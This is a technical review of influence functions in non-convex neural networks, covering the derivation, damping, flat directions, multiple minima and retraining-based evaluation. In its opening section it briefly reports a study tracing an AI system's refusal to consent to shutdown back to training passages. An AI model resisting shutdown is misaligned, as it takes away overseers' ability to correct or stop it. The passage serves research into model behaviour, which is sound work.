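# Influence functions in non-convex neural networks: why the estimates fail and what linearisation methods correct

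## What an influence function estimates and how its accuracy is tested

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual data points can change a fitted model, and the usual reference is a 1974 paper by Frank Hampel. In machine learning, it belongs to training data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so the influence function estimates the results from the one run that already exists.

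*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation, and credit or payment for data owners among the uses of influence functions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into deep learning, and one of its demonstrations was a debugging case. Koh and Liang took the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and deleted 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. They then fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to predict which patients would return, and it misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed the influence of every training record on the error for one misjudged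 child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

People who study large language models want the same information for a different reason, because a model's output looks the same whether it comes from copying or from something more general. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the dialogue and little else. For a model with 52 billion, the top passage was a piece of science fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. This difference bears on whether the larger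 model was stitching phrases together, but how much weight it deserves depends on how accurate the influence estimates are.

### The formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make its errors small. A loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures the error on a single example $z$, and training minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

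We first assume that $R$ is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface lies above the surface in between. A bowl has only one lowest point, so the trained parameters, $\hat\theta$, are unique.

Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

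The response function maps an example's weight to the parameters that training then reaches. At $\varepsilon=0$ it returns the original model. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, so the function returns the model trained without that example.

At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero in every direction. Writing $\nabla$ for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter, the condition for a minimum is

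$$\nabla R(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the equation reduces to $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, which is true only if training reached the minimum, so the derivation assumes this too.

The equation holds for every $\varepsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero:

$$\big[\nabla^2R(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

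Setting $\varepsilon=0$ removes the second term in the bracket. What remains is $\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, the Hessian $H$, and solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With a single parameter it is one number, the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameter moves. With many parameters, the curvature along each eigenvector of the Hessian is the matching eigenvalue. When an eigenvalue is large, the loss rises steeply in that direction, so the training data constrain the parameters more tightly than they do where the eigenvalue is small. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides each component of the example's gradient by the matching eigenvalue, so a component of size 1 moves the parameters by 0.1 where the curvature is 10 and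 by 10 where it is 0.1. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of $z$. The result can be read as the response of a minimum only if every eigenvalue is positive, which they also assume.

To predict a removal, multiply the derivative by $\varepsilon=-1/n$. This is where the change has to be small, because the calculation takes the slope of the response function at $\varepsilon=0$ and follows it in a straight line to $-1/n$. Usually the parameters themselves are of little interest and the question is about a prediction, so a last step applies the chain rule to the loss on a test example:

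$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters trained without $z$. In words, an example matters to a prediction if its gradient and the test example's gradient line up, once the inverse Hessian has stretched the directions in which the data leave the parameters loose.

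Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to a training example, so a positive score means the example raises the test loss and a negative score means it lowers the loss, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. Sindlinger and colleagues report the effect of removing the example, as in the last formula above, so their signs are reversed.

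For a network with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, which is impractical for large networks. Koh and Liang instead compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once per test example, using iterative methods that never construct the full Hessian. They then take the inner product of this vector with the gradient of each training example. Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product is the computationally demanding step.

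### Four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which estimates a typical value of the data 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the best estimate is the mean, 3. There, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is $\theta-6=-3$, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 will change the mean by $\tfrac14\times1\times(-3)=-0.75$. The actual change is $-1$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

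The loss here is bowl-shaped and the minimum is exact, so the whole error comes from the size of the step. The response function is $\theta(\varepsilon)=(3+6\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, which has slope 3 at $\varepsilon=0$. Following the tangent to $\varepsilon=-\tfrac14$ gives 2.25, but the true value is 2. The 6 supplied a quarter of the curvature, and the formula still uses the curvature from before the 6 was removed. Dividing the predicted change, $-0.75$, by one minus that share (the example's leverage) gives the exact change, $-1$. The error is large because there are only four data points, and it would be negligible with 50,000 if no example were much more important than the rest.

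Going from parameters to a test loss adds a second approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard estimate replaces a finite step along the response function with a tangent, then replaces the quantity being measured with a tangent as well. Suppose the test example is 4. Its loss is 0.5 when $\theta=3$ and 2 when $\theta=2$, so removing the 6 raises it by 1.5. The formula predicts a rise of only 0.75. The first tangent gives $\theta=2.25$, and computing the loss exactly at that value would give a rise of about 1.03. So roughly 0.47 of the shortfall comes from the first tangent and 0.28 from the second.

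### Checking against retraining

The obvious ground truth comes from leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the actual change. Researchers do this for a sample of examples and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones.

Koh and Liang first tested influence estimates on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose a misclassified test image and retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. The theory covers this case because the loss of a regularised logistic regression is strictly convex.

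They then tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network built for images, where the theory does not apply. To make repeated retraining practical, they used a tenth of the MNIST training set and only 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training steps the network had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite. They therefore added 0.01 to every eigenvalue to make the matrix safe to invert, a technique called damping. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

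For several years this was the main reason to think that influence functions work on neural networks, but the network was tiny even by the standards of 2017. Koh and Liang also started each retraining from the existing weights instead of from scratch and ran 30,000 more steps, which keeps the new model near the old one and so favours a local estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues later found that the estimates again agreed with retraining for logistic regression but agreed poorly for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, 2022).

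The 0.86 is a Pearson correlation, which equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. Much of the later literature uses Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the values and so depends only on their order. Neither measures whether the predictions are the right size. In the four-number example, the predicted changes in the mean from removing 1, 2, 3 and 6 in turn are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and $-0.75$, and the true ones are 0.67, 0.33, 0 and $-1$. Both correlations are 1, although every prediction except the zero is a quarter too small. The errors can be much larger in real cases. When Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, plotted the losses predicted by two leading methods against the true losses, the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph. Such errors hardly matter for finding the most important examples, but they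 matter a great deal for estimating how much a model would lose by dropping some data.

Leave-one-out tests also require many training runs, because removing one example out of thousands changes a network so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing the gradients that attribution has to store, includes one of the more careful recent tests. It uses GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the experiment trains one model on all the data and 50 more that each lack one sequence, 2,550 runs in all. It then averages the effects of removal and the attribution scores over the seeds. The mean Spearman correlation between them was 0.40 for the new method and 0.36 for an existing one. These numbers are not directly comparable with Koh and Liang's 0.86. The 50 sequences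 were drawn at random before any scores were computed, and I expect them to be harder to rank than the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence.

### Removing many examples at once

Removing a group of examples has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. The simplest test is to delete the examples that a method ranks highest for a prediction, retrain, and check whether the prediction gets worse. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, do this for 100 correctly classified test examples and check whether the retrained network misclassifies them. *LoRIF* applies a version of this test to text, using a training set of 232,585 blocks. Deleting the 128 top-ranked blocks raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text) by about 0.9 on average over ten test passages, and deleting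 the bottom-ranked quarter of the data lowered it by about 4.2. Some of that change comes from the shorter training on a smaller dataset. These tests resemble how a practitioner would use the scores, but they examine only the top and bottom of the ranking.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, covers the whole of it. The procedure for one test example is as follows:

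1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, often half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example, $f(S_j)$.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the recorded outputs and the sums.

In symbols,

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

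and the reported figure is an average over many test examples. A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is what chance would give.

Adding up scores assumes that examples act independently. This holds for influence functions because a first-order expansion in the data weights is a sum with one term per example. It does not hold for actual retraining, where removing either of two near-duplicates may do no harm while removing both does. The LDS therefore tests the individual scores and their additivity together. Because it is a rank correlation, it also ignores the size of the predicted changes. For example, if two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 are kept, the summed influence estimates predict exactly half the true change in the mean for each of the six possible pairs, yet the LDS is 1.

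Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the LDS as the field's standard metric and say that it takes a lot of compute. The benchmark library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Bae, Lin and colleagues use 100 subsets and retrain between 5 and 100 times on each, because two runs on the same subset can give different outputs. Averaging over too few runs lowers the score even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues show that this randomness multiplies the Pearson version of the score by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of runs per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection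 of photographs. With that $\lambda$, a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five runs per subset and about 0.48 with one, so the same LDS can reflect quite different accuracy in papers that use different numbers of runs.

Evaluations also differ in their ground truth. Most compare scores with the average of freshly trained models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so they test predictions of how one particular run would have gone with different data. The share of data removed also matters. Their evaluation scores are close to 1 when they drop 1% of the examples and fall as they drop up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation. Even carefully derived influence scores need to be tested. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) differentiated through the entire training of an 86-million-parameter language model, clipping intermediate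 values that would otherwise have overflowed. The resulting scores looked usable, but their LDS was 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another.

Some researchers avoid this retraining and test whether the scores are useful for something else. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and found that inspecting emails in order of influence uncovered the errors faster than inspecting them in order of loss or at random. Park and colleagues object that such results may depend too much on the task. Sindlinger and colleagues combine the two approaches. They remove every sentence with a given grammatical construction from a training corpus and train a second model on the rest to confirm that the first model learned the construction from those sentences. They then check whether influence scores computed on the full model pick those sentences out. On average the high-scoring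 sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction. A method can pass this test and still have a poor LDS, because finding the right kind of example is easier than predicting the outcome of retraining.

### What can be linearised

Linearising a function means replacing it with its tangent at a chosen point, and methods for neural networks do this to three different functions. The first gives the trained parameters as a function of the data weights, and the derivation above linearises it at the original weighting, $\varepsilon=0$. The second gives the network's outputs as a function of its parameters. Linearising it around the trained parameters turns the Hessian into what Grosse and colleagues call the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs. The third is the training step, which maps one set of parameters to the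 next. Bae and colleagues describe how to chain the derivatives of these steps along the original training run to estimate how a small change in one example's weight affects the final model.

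## How negative curvature and multiple minima break the estimate

The derivation of the influence function assumed a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a model at its minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, and training often stops before reaching any minimum. However, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. If the model is at a local minimum where every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, a small change in the data weights moves that minimum smoothly, and the formula gives the direction and rate of the movement, even if the loss has other minima. This holds only for data weights close enough to the original ones, and the underlying theorem doesn't specify how close.

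A loss with a single parameter $t$ is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

$$f(t)=\tfrac14t^4-\tfrac12t^2.$$

The graph of the loss looks like a W, with minima at $t=-1$ and $t=1$ and a hilltop between them at $t=0$. The slope is $t^3-t$, and the curvature is $3t^2-1$, which equals 2 at both minima and $-1$ at the hilltop. Suppose that removing some training data adds a tilt $ct$ to this loss, with $c$ positive. Removing real data usually changes the curvature too, as it did with the four numbers, but a tilt does not, so any error here comes from the shape of the original loss. The slope of the tilt is $c$, so the influence estimate of the shift in $t$ is $-c/(3t^2-1)$.

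### Negative curvature

Suppose training stops early, at $t=0.3$, on the way down from the hilltop to the minimum at 1. The curvature there is $-0.73$, so the estimate is $+1.37c$, a move to the right. This has the wrong sign. The tilt pushes to the left and slows the descent towards 1, so a run of the same length without the removed data would stop at a lower $t$.

This happens because the formula fits a parabola to the loss and finds the point where the tilted parabola is level. That point is the bottom of a valley when the curvature is positive, but the top of a hill when it is negative. At $t=0$ the estimate for $c=0.1$ is $+0.1$, which is close to the hilltop's actual new position of about 0.101, but training would not settle there. A model left at 0 would instead move left and stop near $-1.05$.

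The formula fails in this way along every direction with a negative Hessian eigenvalue, though it may work well along the others. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), training usually ends at a point where most directions are flat or almost flat and a few curve downwards. Even a few such directions can cause large errors in the estimate, because a slightly negative eigenvalue has an inverse of large magnitude.

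Negative curvature also breaks the algorithms that compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Koh and Liang use two. Conjugate gradients finds $H^{-1}v$ by minimising $\tfrac12x^\top Hx-v^\top x$ over $x$, which has no minimum if $H$ has a negative eigenvalue. The other algorithm sums a series in which each term is the previous one multiplied by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier in a direction with curvature $-0.73$ is 1.073, so the terms grow about 1,100-fold in 100 steps instead of shrinking towards zero.

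### Damping

The usual patch is damping, which Koh and Liang applied to their convolutional network. With a positive constant $\lambda$,

$$H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\quad\text{becomes}\quad(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue $h$ turns into $h+\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to be larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue. With enough damping and a small enough step size, the series converges to the damped inverse, as *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) shows.

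Too little damping can be worse than none. At $t=0.3$, $\lambda=0.5$ changes the curvature from $-0.73$ to $-0.23$, and the estimate becomes $+4.3c$, which still has the wrong sign and is three times as large as without damping. With $\lambda=1$ the curvature is $0.27$ and the estimate is $-3.7c$, which has the right sign. But the same $\lambda$ applies in every direction, including those where the curvature is already positive. At the minimum $t=1$, $\lambda=1$ shrinks a good estimate from $-0.5c$ to $-0.33c$.

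Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the parameters back towards their trained values, gives the damped formula. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) likewise shows that a term keeping random samples of the parameters near the trained model reappears as the damping constant. Ordinary retraining includes no such pull, so *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), following an argument by Bae and colleagues, lists damping among the reasons why influence estimates disagree with retraining.

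There is no standard value for $\lambda$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sets it in proportion to the largest absolute eigenvalue and tries factors from 0.001 to 10.

Even an accurate influence estimate for a partly trained model may not describe the finished one, because one example's influence on another can change sign during training. Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things, then retrained it without individual examples and compared the losses throughout training. Such a network learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow in the first stage and raised it in the second.

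### Flat directions

A Hessian with negative eigenvalues can still be inverted, even if the inverse is misleading, unless it is singular, meaning that at least one eigenvalue is zero. Neural networks easily produce singular Hessians because different parameters can give the same outputs. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a minimum, so the data do not determine where on the curve the model should be. At $a=b=1$ the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which $a$ rises as $b$ falls by the same amount.

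This kind of flatness is often harmless. If a loss depends only on the product $ab$, its gradient at $a=b=1$ lies along $(1,1)$ and has no component along the flat direction $(1,-1)$. The pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero, gives a sensible answer in this case. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on small random batches of data. They assume, among other things, that step sizes shrink suitably, that the run approaches a set of local minima fast enough, and that the removed example's gradient has no component along the flat directions there. Under these assumptions, the true sensitivity of the run to an example's weight converges to the pseudo-inverse formula plus a part that lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. When they trained a network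 to predict the strength of concrete, the gradient of its output had only a tiny component in those directions, so the missing part hardly affected the predictions.

Directions that are almost flat cause more trouble. Inverting an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies the gradient component in that direction, including any noise, by 10,000. The threshold for treating a direction as flat is a matter of choice. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) treats every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value as zero, and uses no damping because damping would bias its comparison of different curvature matrices. It does not test other cut-offs. A cut-off of this kind also leaves clearly negative eigenvalues in place. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix removes them but adds a further approximation.

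### A minimum that moves too far

Suppose now that training has finished and the model sits at $t=1$, where the curvature is 2. This curvature is neither negative nor close to zero, so the formula should work best here. It predicts a shift of $-c/2$. The true minimum after the removal solves $t^3-t+c=0$.

| Tilt $c$ | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.054 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
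| 0.4 | −0.20 | −2.16 |

For $c=0.1$ the estimate is good. For $c=0.3$ it captures only 70% of the true shift, because the valley gets shallower as the minimum moves left. By the time the minimum reaches 0.79 the curvature has dropped from 2 to 0.86, so each further bit of tilt moves it more than twice as far as at the start, while the formula still divides by 2. The leading term of the error in the predicted shift is

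$$-\frac{f'''(t)}{2\,f''(t)^3}\,c^2,$$

where $f''$ is the curvature and $f'''$ is the rate at which the curvature changes. At $t=1$ this equals $-\tfrac38c^2$. The linear estimate is therefore least reliable where the curvature changes quickly or is small to begin with.

At $c=2/(3\sqrt3)$, about 0.385, the minimum and the hilltop meet at $t\approx0.58$ and both disappear. With any stronger tilt, the loss slopes down all the way to the minimum on the left. So at $c=0.4$ a model that continues training from $t=1$ ends near $t=-1.16$, having moved 2.16, almost eleven times the predicted distance. Between $c=0.38$ and $c=0.4$, the estimated shift changes only from $-0.19$ to $-0.20$, because the gradient and curvature at $t=1$ contain no sign of the jump. Adding the second-order term at $c=0.4$ would change the estimate only to $-0.26$, and damping would move the original estimate closer to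 zero.

All of this assumes that retraining starts from the existing model. When it starts from scratch, it can reach the other minimum at any tilt. At $c=0.1$ there are still two minima, at 0.95 and $-1.05$, and the hilltop between them has moved from 0 to 0.101. A run that starts at $t=0.05$ goes to 1 with all the data and to $-1.05$ without the removed part, although the formula predicts a shift of only $-0.05$. A run that starts at $-0.5$ ends at the left minimum even with all the data. Comparing it with the original model would give an "effect" of $-2$ that has nothing to do with the data. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* makes a similar point about real networks, that the initial parameters affect the retrained model more than the removed data do.

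The definition of the response function has the same problem. It uses the lowest point of the reweighted loss, which is in the left valley for every positive $c$. A model at $t=1$ would have to jump to that valley as soon as $c$ rises above zero.

One way to give a number to such jumps is to ask about an average over models. Lee and colleagues do this with the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters. In the example, let the probability of $t$ be proportional to $e^{-\beta f(t)}$, where a larger $\beta$ concentrates it more tightly in the two valleys. The average of $t$ then changes with $c$ at a rate of $-\beta$ times the variance of $t$. For large $\beta$, the variance consists of about $1/(2\beta)$ within each valley and about 1 between the valleys, so the rate is roughly

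$$-\tfrac12-\beta.$$

The $-\tfrac12$ is the ordinary influence estimate. The $-\beta$ is the effect of probability moving from the right valley to the left, which the ordinary formula leaves out. With $\beta=20$, this omitted effect is forty times as large as the ordinary estimate. In a real network, the relative size of the two parts depends on how much the minima's predictions differ. If two minima give the same outputs, a jump between them does not change the test loss.

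### The Iris experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much these problems matter in practice. They began with networks small enough that they could compute and invert the Hessian exactly, so errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product could not explain a poor result. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on the full Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. After training, they chose the test flower with the highest loss, removed individual training flowers, and retrained for 7,500 steps from the existing parameters. They compared the estimated and actual changes in that loss for the most influential 16.6% of the training set.

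For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the parameters during training and, like damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Damping changes only the estimate, whereas weight decay also changes the original and retrained models, so with weight decay the estimate and the ground truth still refer to the same loss. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001. The predicted parameter changes then differed much more from the true ones. This fits the error formula above, in which low curvature makes the linear estimate unreliable.

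The estimates were less accurate for larger networks. When the width rose from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably as depth rose to 8 layers, and beyond 5 layers the sizes of the predicted parameter changes also matched the true ones poorly. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian increased with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that this growing curvature partly explains the errors.

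That explanation is doubtful. In the one-parameter example, high curvature makes the error smaller if the curvature changes at the same rate. A large top eigenvalue may accompany rapidly changing curvature elsewhere, but it does not by itself make the estimate bad. Basu and colleagues also report that stronger weight decay in a deeper network raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and lowered the curvature of the loss. They take this as support for their explanation, but weight decay also raises the smallest eigenvalues, which would improve the estimate anyway.

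### Larger image models

For larger networks, they retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, again starting from the existing parameters. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. LeNet is an early convolutional network, and the VGG and ResNet models are deeper ones.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
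|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network, modelled on Koh and Liang's, again gave good results, but it was the exception. The estimates mostly became less accurate as the networks got deeper. Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks gave better estimates without it. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 retrained models, which gives a standard error of very roughly 0.16, so the smaller differences mean little. Changing only the test image moved the small network's correlation between 0.38 and 0.92. Correlations also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced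 the most influential training images with images around the 30th percentile of influence.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for a ResNet50 were below 0.15 for both test images. But the ground truth was unreliable here too. Training the original model for two more passes over the full dataset, with no photographs removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of leaving out a single photograph, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence against the formula.

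### The reply

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, each time from new random initial parameters. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They write that the largest eigenvalue still grew with network size, though the caption to their plot reports no significant difference. If it did grow, the estimates did not become detectably less accurate, which is further reason to doubt that this growth causes the errors.

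The repetition is an improvement, but the two experiments also differ in that Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and, after removing a flower, retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the usual classification losses are convex in the remaining parameters, however deep the network is. This design removed most of the non-convexity whose effect was in dispute, so it is not surprising that depth made no difference.

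Epifano and colleagues also object that Spearman correlation can mislead. They show two plots, both with a correlation of about 0.85. The estimates follow the true changes in one but differ widely from them in the other. They also question retraining from the existing parameters. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it jumped about, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum, as it does in the double-well example at $c=0.4$. Basu and colleagues had compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar parameters and correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to large models and datasets. The year before, Bae and colleagues had separately questioned whether retraining was the right test at all.

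The two papers reach the same conclusion about larger models. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Hong and colleagues provide better evidence on how network size affects the estimates. They used 1,797 small images of digits and computed influence for all the layers. For each setting they retrained about 5,000 times, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training set, so that luck in a single run had little effect. Accuracy, measured by the LDS, fell as depth rose from 1 to 4 to 8, even with the exact Hessian. Widening a one-layer network from 32 to 128 units had a much smaller effect. These results support Basu and colleagues' findings on depth more than those on width. But all the networks in the depth comparison trained for 100 passes over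 the data, and the deepest one gave better estimates after longer training, so some of the drop in accuracy with depth may come from stopping further from a minimum.

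## Where the variance comes from and what averaging does

Hong and colleagues retrained 50 networks on each subset because the randomness of training makes the ground truth noisy. This randomness also makes the influence estimate noisy, because the gradients and the Hessian come from one trained model, and another seed would have produced a different model. Estimating the inverse-Hessian-vector product from random samples of the data or with limited numerical precision adds more noise.

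### Splitting the error

Let $F$ be the test loss after retraining without some example, and $P$ the loss that an attribution method predicts. $F$ varies with the random seed. For a fixed prediction, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-F)^2\big]=\big(P-\mathbb{E}[F]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(F).$$

The cross term vanishes because $F-\mathbb{E}[F]$ averages to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term the reducible error and the second the irreducible error. No attribution method can lower the second term, which depends only on how much training varies from run to run.

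The prediction also varies if it comes from one randomly trained model. When the seeds of the original and retrained models are independent, the reducible part splits again:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-F)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[P]-\mathbb{E}[F]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(P)+\operatorname{Var}(F).$$

The first term is now the squared bias. $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ includes variance from differences between trained models and from solver noise. Averaging scores over several trained models shrinks $\operatorname{Var}(P)$, and averaging the ground truth over several retrained models shrinks the contribution of $\operatorname{Var}(F)$, but neither changes the bias.

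Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise in a small convolutional network. They trained on 150 MNIST images of three handwritten digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could examine every pair of training and test images. They trained ten networks both with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each network. They then tested whether the average effect of removing an image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-value, which is high when noise hides the effect.

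| Training images | What varies between runs | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

The initial parameters cause more of the noise than the batch order does. Larger networks were also noisier. With only the batch order varying on MNIST, the leave-one-out p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with one more convolutional layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters. The p-values are not well calibrated, since a correct test would average about 0.5 even if no image had any effect. They are therefore more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities.

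A stable score can still be wrong. The cosine of the angle between the two examples' gradients is a substitute for influence that takes little compute. On MNIST with varying initial parameters, its average p-value was 0.003, while that of the true effects was 0.331. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence.

They also found that no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. But ten training runs are too few to distinguish a biased estimate from a noisy test. Suppose that removing an example changes a test loss by a tenth of that loss's standard deviation between runs. The difference between two averages over $R$ runs each has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/R}$ standard deviations, so reducing the error to half the effect takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

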